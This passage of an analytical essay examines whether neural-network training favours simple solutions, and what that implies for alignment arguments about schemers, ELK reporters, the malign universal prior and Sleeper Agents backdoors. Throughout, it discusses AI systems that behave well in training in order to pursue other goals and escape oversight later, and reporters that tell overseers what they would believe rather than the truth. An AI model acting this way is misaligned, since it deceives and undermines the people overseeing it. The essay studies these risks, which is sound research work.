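Suppose a program has 100 symbols, each with one possible misreading that affects the output independently of the others. Its λ is 50. A second program uses 20 more symbols to run the same code three times and take a majority vote. The original 100 symbols now contribute at most 25 and the new ones at most 10, so λ is at most 35. A learner that favors a small λ would select the second program, even though it is 20% longer.

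Murfet and Troiani also worked through a real example, a machine that checks whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. Its code can be perturbed in 30 independent directions. When they ran the machine for two steps on strings of one or two letters, the loss rose as w² in only four of those directions. Its λ is therefore below 15, the value it would have if every direction contributed ½.

In this theory, a Bayesian learner, which weighs all weight settings by how well they explain the data, favours the region with the smallest value of

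n × loss + λ ln n.

With little data, a slightly wrong solution can therefore be favored over an exact one. If the wrong solution's loss is higher by 0.001 per example but its λ is lower by 10, it is favored until there are about 117,000 examples. Exact solutions have equal loss terms, so the one with the lower λ is favored, even if they compute the same function. These results describe Bayesian inference with a lot of data, and researchers do not yet know how closely gradient descent follows them.

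### Low-hanging fruit

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights. A 2023 post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, argues that training therefore adds whatever partial solution most easily lowers the loss, then builds on it. Training rarely starts over with a simpler method that solves the whole task, because the existing pieces already work and the new method may not help until it is nearly complete.

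If learning worked by guessing bits, a solution made of two 10-bit pieces, each useful by itself, would take at most 2 × 1,024 guesses to find. A 15-bit solution that is useless until complete could take 32,768. The learner would usually find the 20-bit solution first, although its description is longer. Gradient descent does not guess at random, so the numbers only illustrate why being learnable in pieces can matter more than being short.

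The hypothesis predicts that networks will tend to combine many shallow pieces working in parallel. It doesn't rule out deep algorithms, because later pieces can use the outputs of earlier ones. It also predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will learn at least part of both.

The post tests the second prediction with images that each contain a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which is enough to give the answer. The network learned separate modules for the two clues at similar rates. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that preserved the digit module but disabled the pattern module, the whole network's loss rose. They had expected it to stay flat, since the digits alone are enough in principle.

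The post explains the rise with a calculation. Suppose each module is certain and correct on 90% of images and guesses among ten answers on the rest. Either module alone has a loss of 0.1 × log₂10 ≈ 0.33 bits per image. If the two modules are uncertain about independent sets of images, both have to guess on 1% of images, and the loss falls to 0.033 bits. The loss therefore still slopes down toward a network with both modules after the first one works well.

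This fits the hypothesis, but a learner that minimises description length would also end up with both modules. The second module saves about 0.3 bits per image, so if it took 1,000 bits to describe, it would shorten the total description after about 3,300 images.

Modular addition gives mixed evidence. Each frequency is a useful piece of the solution, and the post reports that networks add frequencies during training. But they often add two or three at almost the same time, whereas a purely greedy search should find them one by one at random intervals. The post acknowledges that this complicates its account.

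Tasks where a short rule competes with a collection of partial ones are a better test, and results on several of them support the hypothesis. Charton's networks extended their list of divisors one prime at a time and never switched to Euclid's method. Pythia's heuristics for arithmetic built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. The multiplication networks that Bai and colleagues trained on answers alone never learned the middle digits, although the same architecture could learn them with extra training signals. Parity of many bits has no partial solution, which is consistent with networks usually failing to learn it without intermediate answers.

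Grokking is the clearest evidence against the claim that training rarely replaces a solution the network has already learned. In grokking, a network first memorises a table that fits the training pairs, then replaces it with a rule. Transformers trained to sort also reorganised their attention heads into a simpler division of labour.

How the rule develops during grokking is still compatible with the hypothesis. A few frequencies can slightly improve the scores while the network still relies mostly on the table, so the rule can form gradually alongside the table without first increasing the loss. Partly learning Euclid's method has no obvious similar benefit, because a network that carries out only the first few divisions it needs has two smaller numbers with the same greatest common divisor but still has to find that divisor.

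## What this implies for arguments from simplicity priors

Several arguments in AI alignment treat training as a rough version of an ideal learner that prefers short programs. Some conclude that training will tend to produce deceptive systems, and others that the systems will tend to behave as intended. Both kinds of argument depend on how closely real training resembles that learner.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

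The ideal learner comes from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Its universal prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program 20 bits longer than another therefore has about a millionth of its weight. The learner discards every program that contradicts the data and predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

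These weights let the learner generalise even though wrong rules far outnumber right ones. For addition modulo 113, 12,769 × 112 ≈ 1.43 million functions are wrong on exactly one pair. A program for one of them has to specify the pair and the wrong answer, which takes about 20.4 bits and so divides its weight by about 1.43 million. This cancels out the number of such functions, so their combined weight relative to the correct rule depends only on the length of the code that introduces an exception. If that code takes 20 bits, the correct rule outweighs all the one-exception functions together by about a million to one.

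On any sequence of data, the learner's total log loss is also guaranteed to exceed that of any computable predictor by at most roughly the length of that predictor's program. But its predictions, like Kolmogorov complexity, are not computable. Even searching through short programs soon becomes impractical. *LLM-ERM* (2025), a paper on learning programs from examples, notes that there are 10²⁰ candidate programs of 20 symbols from a 10-symbol alphabet.

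### The common form of the argument

Most arguments from simplicity have this form:

1. Of two solutions that fit the training data equally well, training favours the simpler one.
2. X is simpler than Y.
3. So training will probably produce X rather than Y.

The argument works only if "simpler" means the same thing in both premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, distinguishes three meanings. The first is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. The second is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. The third, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, is a high prior probability. Under the third meaning the argument is circular, because "X is simple" already means that X is likely, which is the conclusion.

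The results on algorithmic tasks give different support to different measures.

| Meaning of "simpler" | Evidence that training favours it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter program | Modular-addition networks replace a memorised table with a rule | With too few training pairs they keep the table, although the rule is far shorter; ordinary networks can learn the parity of 3 bits out of 50 but fail on the parity of all 50 |
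| Smaller weight norm | It explains why the amount of data decides between the table and the rule | Some networks grok without weight decay |
| Larger share of random weight settings | Trained and randomly drawn classifiers of handwritten digits make similar errors | The match breaks down when training substantially changes the network's features |
| Easier to reach by small improvements | Networks learn common divisors one prime at a time and never switch to Euclid's method | In grokking, a rule replaces a solution that already fits the training data |

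Two solutions that give the same answers also rarely have the same loss, which is what gradient descent minimizes. A clock with one frequency adds correctly modulo 113, but five frequencies give a larger margin and so a lower loss. Comparing only the lengths of two correct solutions leaves out this difference in loss.

Carlsmith's preferred reason for expecting a bias toward simplicity is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of the network's parameters free for other tasks. This reason is weak for the small networks in most of these experiments, which are trained on one task and have far more parameters than it needs. It is stronger for a language model, which has to fit many tasks into the same weights.

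### Simpler goals for schemers

A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) points out that a schemer and an aligned model behave identically during training, so performance cannot determine which one training produces. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that perform equally well. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies the objects by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data just as well.

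Carlsmith describes how Hubinger turns this into a comparison of description lengths. A model's total complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, its procedure for finding good actions, and its goal. In the toy analysis, schemers and aligned models have the same world model and procedure, so only their goals differ. An aligned model needs the particular goal its trainers intended, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends. Training could therefore pick the schemer goal with the shortest description.

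Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but estimates that this saves very few parameters. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer still needs the concept to understand what its trainers want, so it can save parameters only on the part of its goal that refers to a concept the model already has. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, that reference needs no more than about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the largest saving is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

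A defender of the argument could reply that the number of bits saved matters, not their share of the model. Under Solomonoff's prior, a goal that takes 50 fewer bits to describe is about a quadrillion times as likely, however large the rest of the model is. The disagreement is then about how strongly training responds to each bit saved.

Modular addition suggests that training can respond very weakly to differences in description length. For 1,000 training pairs, a list of answers takes 6,820 bits and the rule takes 72, so the universal prior would favour the rule by a factor of about 2^6,700. Networks trained with weight decay on so few pairs still memorise the answers. Even networks that learn the rule keep thousands of bits of arbitrary detail in their hidden units, so a difference of 50 bits would have very little effect.

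One could also reply that the case for expecting schemers rests on the variety of goals that lead to scheming, or on the order in which a model acquires its abilities, and never depended on small differences in bits. This fairly describes much of the debate, and Carlsmith also thinks the counting argument is stronger without an appeal to simplicity. But anyone who replies this way can no longer use program length as a reason to expect schemers.

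Comparing only the simplicity of goals also ignores the extra reasoning that schemers need and other models do not, such as working out when to defect. Carlsmith considers this the main argument against schemers among arguments based only on the finished model. In a network that answers in one pass, extra steps of reasoning can require extra weights. The simplicity argument also leads to an odd prediction. If training selected strongly for short goals and the route it took did not matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

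Hubinger applies the simplicity analysis to a world of low path dependence, in which similar training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happens early in training. He leaned slightly toward this view in 2022, partly because of grokking. With enough training pairs, networks that grok do converge on the same function, although the frequencies they use still depend on their random starting weights. But the test pairs come from the same small table as the training pairs, whereas scheming concerns behaviour in situations unlike training. Hubinger cites evidence against convergence in such situations. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on exactly the same data, sometimes generalised in completely different ways.

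When considering high path dependence, Hubinger instead asks how many changes a model needs to become a schemer and how much each change improves its performance. This version of the argument fits the evidence about gradient descent much better. A schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding of its own training, and reasoning that connects the two. If these parts are useful only in combination, they resemble the stack for Dyck-2, which evolutionary search failed to find even though the objective favoured it. But if a capable model already has most of them for other purposes, the last step may be small. Llama similarly already had an adder, so it only had to learn the conversions to answer questions about months. Experiments on algorithmic tasks cannot show which comparison is closer.

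Some sceptics, such as Wheaton in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, think it very unlikely that a model will have a slightly wrong goal, come to understand its situation, and then cooperate in order to escape oversight later. A sceptical character in *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* (2024) objects to inferring such behaviour from job seekers and politicians, who often hide their motives, and asks for a causal mechanism that networks share with people. Comparing program lengths does not supply such a mechanism, though an account of the training path could.

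### Counting schemers

According to the counting argument, many different goals would lead a model to scheme and earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn the same reward. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer. This argument does not require schemers to have simple goals. Carlsmith favours a looser version, in which the number of ways to end up with a schemer is only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

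Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has hundreds of millions of digits. Nearly all of those functions fail on new pairs, so the same reasoning would predict that the network fails too, but it generalised. They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

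The random-network experiments are evidence against assigning every function equal prior probability, because networks with random weights compute some functions vastly more often than others. Assigning every goal equal prior probability is no better justified.

Belrose and Pope make the stronger claim that networks almost always learn patterns that generalise, if imperfectly. Algorithmic tasks provide clear exceptions, such as modular addition with too few training pairs. *LLM-ERM* reports that, on tasks with short programs, transformers trained by gradient descent overfitted even with 100,000 examples, while a search guided by a language model solved the same tasks with as few as 200. The parody still shows that a count alone can mislead, but networks' success on other tasks doesn't mean they always avoid bad solutions.

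Carlsmith replied in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting possibilities can give the wrong answer once and still be a reasonable method when little else is known. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess for where a stranger ate. If the town also has many more cinemas than golf courses, learning that the stranger played golf changes that guess very little. A better objection would identify the preference that keeps networks from overfitting and show that it also makes schemers less likely. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which leads back to the argument about goals.

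Hubinger's reply, in the same discussion, is that one should count programs instead of functions. He imagines writing a goal as an endless string of random bits:

- Specifying the simplest aligned goal takes a bits.
- Specifying that the goal is a long-term one takes l bits.
- Choosing one particular long-term goal takes another b bits.

Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes a = 30 bits, the prefix shared by all schemers takes l = 20 bits, and the simplest particular schemer goal takes b = 15 more. That schemer goal then takes 35 bits in total, so it is 32 times less likely than the simplest aligned goal. But every string that starts with the 20-bit prefix leads to some schemer, so schemers as a group are 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely as that aligned goal.

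The same arithmetic makes the universal prior generalise on modular addition, where the functions with one exception are outweighed because of the code they share. It answers the parody and still relies on counting. The conclusion depends on l being smaller than a, and on nearly every continuation of those l bits giving a goal that works. Hubinger presents both as assumptions, and nobody has measured either length.

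Belrose objected that a prior with exponentially more weight on shorter programs is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and that there is no reason to expect conclusions about Turing machines to hold for networks. Hubinger answered that the exponential follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both statements are correct, but Hubinger's does not address the objection about networks. For a network, random weights would replace random bits, and the relevant quantity would be the share of weight settings that produce any kind of schemer. Researchers have estimated such shares for functions of seven bits, but not for goals. They would also have to show that training matches random draws in networks that learn new features, where the match is known to weaken.

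Belrose and Pope also argue that known biases count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. The difficulty of learning full parity shows that such a bias can be strong. But a function whose output changes only on rare inputs can still have low average sensitivity. For example, a function of 20 bits that gives one answer when all of them are 1 and another otherwise has an average sensitivity of 40/2²⁰, or about 0.00004, compared with 20 for parity. A bias against average sensitivity would therefore do little to prevent a change of behaviour that depends on a rare combination of cues.

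### Reporters that simulate people

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from ARC, describes a different alignment problem. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show, and researchers want to train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions from the system's internal state. The reporter could be a direct translator, which would report the information in that state, or a human simulator, which would report what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief took the diamond and put a convincing fake in front of the camera, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the simulator would report that it is still there.

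The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and those are the cases people can label correctly. ARC considers several ways to get better labels, including having the vault's operators, who know what they did, label the results, and having AI assistants help people understand more. For each, ARC describes a reporter that reasons as well as possible with the improved human concepts and still fails when the system's knowledge goes beyond them. ARC concludes that better data is not enough and training also needs a penalty or an inductive bias that favours the translator.

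A preference for short descriptions may favour the wrong reporter. The simulator's length depends on the complexity of human beliefs, while the translator has to connect those beliefs to the system's world model, which may grow without limit. Suppose the simulator takes a billion bits and the translator takes 1% of the length of the world model. The translator is then a tenth of the simulator's length if the world model takes 10 billion bits, but ten times its length if the world model takes a trillion. Reuse could shift this balance either way, because the system may already contain a model of people that the simulator can use, or a concept of the diamond that the translator can use.

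ARC works with the worst case. One side proposes a training method, the other looks for a plausible case in which it fails, and one such case is enough to reject the method. ARC therefore does not need to show that ordinary training prefers the shorter reporter, and its concern stands even though training often misses the shortest solution. But this finding is a further difficulty for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with a length penalty, because training could fail to find the translator even if the penalty favoured it, as happened with the compiled parity solution of Shaw and colleagues.

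If networks build solutions from whatever pieces help soonest, a mixture of the two reporters seems more likely than either alone. For some questions, the easiest improvement may be to link one of the system's concepts directly to the answer, and for others it may be to guess what a viewer would believe. The network trained on images with two clues, each sufficient by itself, learned a module for each clue. By analogy, a reporter might contain parts of both methods, and its answer about the fake diamond would depend on which part contributed the larger score.

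Some of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples may also be hard for training to reach. *ELK prize results* discusses proposals that would detect a human simulator by testing whether it helps with other predictions about people. The counterexample is a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that having it makes predicting people no easier. Some setting of the weights may implement such a simulator, but gradient descent may not find it, just as it usually fails to find the weights that solve full parity exactly. This is relevant to estimating what training will do in practice, but it provides no guarantee, because nobody has shown that training cannot reach scrambled simulators.

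### Agents inside the universal prior

Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior could be manipulated. The prior puts no limit on how long a program may run, so it includes short programs that simulate entire universes with simple laws. In some of these universes, intelligent beings might evolve and realize that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could make their universe output correct predictions until a decision they care about, and then a false one. If the laws and the place to read the output take fewer bits to specify than an honest predictor of the same data, the manipulated predictions could dominate the prior's predictions.

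When data follow a rule as short as (a+b)%113, a simulated universe is unlikely to have a shorter description than the rule. The argument is about complicated data, for which an honest predictor might need many bits.

Carlsmith doubts that such unbounded arguments should get much weight, if any. He also notes that the scheming they describe differs from ordinary scheming. For example, the schemer might be simulating the person who consults it. In the discussion of the counting essay, Belrose accepted that Solomonoff's prior may be malign in this sense, and treated that as a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning.

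Two limits on neural networks and their training support Belrose's conclusion. First, a network that answers in one pass performs a fixed number of operations, so it cannot run a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years. Second, gradient descent would have no useful partial version to improve, because a simulated universe makes no useful predictions until its inhabitants have evolved and decided to make them. Systems that write out long chains of reasoning have more running time, which loosens the first limit but not the second.

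Part of the concern does not depend on simulated universes. A learned solution might contain a process with its own goals that predicts well because doing so serves those goals. This is the same argument as the one for scheming, and supporting it requires evidence about networks rather than about the universal prior.

### Simplicity as a reason for optimism

The same form of argument can support the opposite conclusion. If the intended behaviour is the simplest rule that fits the training data, a bias toward simplicity will make networks generalise as intended.

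Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, in which a network that overfits is simpler because it can do something trivial, such as always giving the same answer, on inputs outside the training set. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function does not seem simple. His reply holds on some tasks, such as modular addition, where a table of the training answers is usually far longer than the correct expression, even before adding the trivial rule for all other pairs.

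But the intended rule is not always the simplest one that fits the data. Hubinger describes an agent trained on a video game whose goal was to collect a gold coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Changing the training data by moving the coin would rule out this alternative. Even when the data rule out every shorter alternative, training may still produce partial rules, as Llama's trouble with converting large sums into months suggests.

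Arguments from simplicity face a further problem when the rule is a goal. A simplicity bias may help networks predict the world because the world's patterns are themselves simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation does not carry over to goals, because there is no correct goal for the bias to lead to unless some form of moral realism is true. The bias could therefore help a network generalise well on facts without giving it a matching tendency to acquire the goals its trainers intended.

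Hubinger draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the success of networks. He thinks deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data, so it becomes more likely the more training favours compact patterns over memorisation. The two sides disagree about which behaviour is simpler, and successful generalisation cannot settle this because both use it as evidence.

Belrose and Pope expect AI systems to learn many context-dependent heuristics, with no separate slot that holds a goal. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in language models look much like this. Such piecemeal solutions offer little support for an argument that holds everything fixed except a short goal. They also offer less assurance in unfamiliar situations, where the heuristics that worked in training may not apply.

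### Deep learning as program synthesis

The most developed optimistic account of simplicity bias, Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), is about why deep learning works. It does not address whether a trained network's goals will be good. Furman proposes that training is a practical way to search for simple programs, built from small parts, that explain the data. His evidence includes modular-addition networks that use a trigonometric method and image classifiers that combine edge detectors into detectors for shapes and then objects. Solomonoff's learner is the ideal version of such a search, and Furman suggests that gradient descent reaches similar solutions in a different way.

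A reader objected that this is really a claim about simple functions. A lookup table and a trigonometric method generalise identically if they compute the same function, and all networks with the same architecture and precision have the same raw length. Furman replied that the objection omits a level between the weights and the function, which he calls the effective program. He compared a network to a configurable chip. Every configuration file for the chip has the same number of bits, but some resulting circuits are much simpler than others because they leave large parts of the chip unused.

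Furman adds that gradient descent has access only to the program a network currently implements and to small changes in it, so two networks that compute the same function can develop differently under further training. This matters for the counting networks that started from exact weights, because what happened to them depended on the slope around those weights as well as on the function they computed. The reader's point also stands, because a claim about generalisation is a claim about the function. The hypothesis still lacks a definition of the effective program that would let someone measure its length. Furman acknowledges that making the idea precise is not easy, and looks to singular learning theory for help.

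The reader also asked whether a function's weight in this account is just the probability that random weights compute it. Furman thought this might be about 80% of the explanation and gave pseudorandom functions as an example of what it leaves out. These functions have short programs, but their outputs look random to anyone without the key. A large enough network can compute each one with some setting of its weights, so an ideal Bayesian learner could find it, but training that runs in a practical amount of time cannot, because that would break the corresponding cryptography. Parity is also easy for the ideal learner and hard for gradient descent, though for a different reason. Furman therefore expects training to construct programs step by step instead of searching through a list of them, which is why he prefers the word "synthesis".

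This version of the hypothesis fits much of the evidence on algorithmic tasks. Networks learn procedures with identifiable parts, and Michaud and colleagues could turn about half of the networks they studied into correct Python programs. The claim that the search favours short programs has less support. Networks often find a short rule when it has useful intermediate stages, as adding angles does, but they tend to learn something longer or fail when the rule needs a loop or is useless until complete. *LLM-ERM* compares gradient descent with a search over actual programs, which needed hundreds of times fewer examples on the paper's tasks.

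The distinction between building and searching matters for the arguments about schemers and reporters. A search that tries programs from shortest to longest would find the shortest deceptive program if it were shorter than every honest one. A process that builds on existing parts may never get close to that program, or may reach a longer deceptive one because the parts for it happen to be available.

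### From toy tasks to large models

All of this evidence comes from toy tasks, which may not predict how large models behave. Most of the networks are small and learn a single task from noiseless data. Large language models learn many tasks at once, most of which have no exact target rule, and often go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text.

A result about small models can fail for larger ones. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, which Hubinger cites in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, researchers trained language models to behave deceptively when a certain cue appeared. Later training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. As a critic in the same discussion pointed out, the experiments provide little evidence about whether the behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

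A single reliable failure refutes any argument that depends on training always selecting the shortest description. The toy tasks of modular addition with few training pairs, greatest common divisors and full parity each provide such a failure, even though their short exact rules and clean data should have made them favourable cases. These tasks are much less informative about weaker claims, such as that training usually leans toward simple solutions, and they give no estimate of how often a large model would become a schemer.

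Description length could also influence large models more than small ones. Training on more text than a model's weights can store should favour compact solutions, and Llama's use of one adder for numbers, months and hours is consistent with that. But models in the same family answer arithmetic questions with thousands of overlapping heuristics, and the Pythia models became harder to compress as they trained. Large models may therefore economise by sharing parts between tasks, while their procedure for any one task remains much longer than the shortest known rule.
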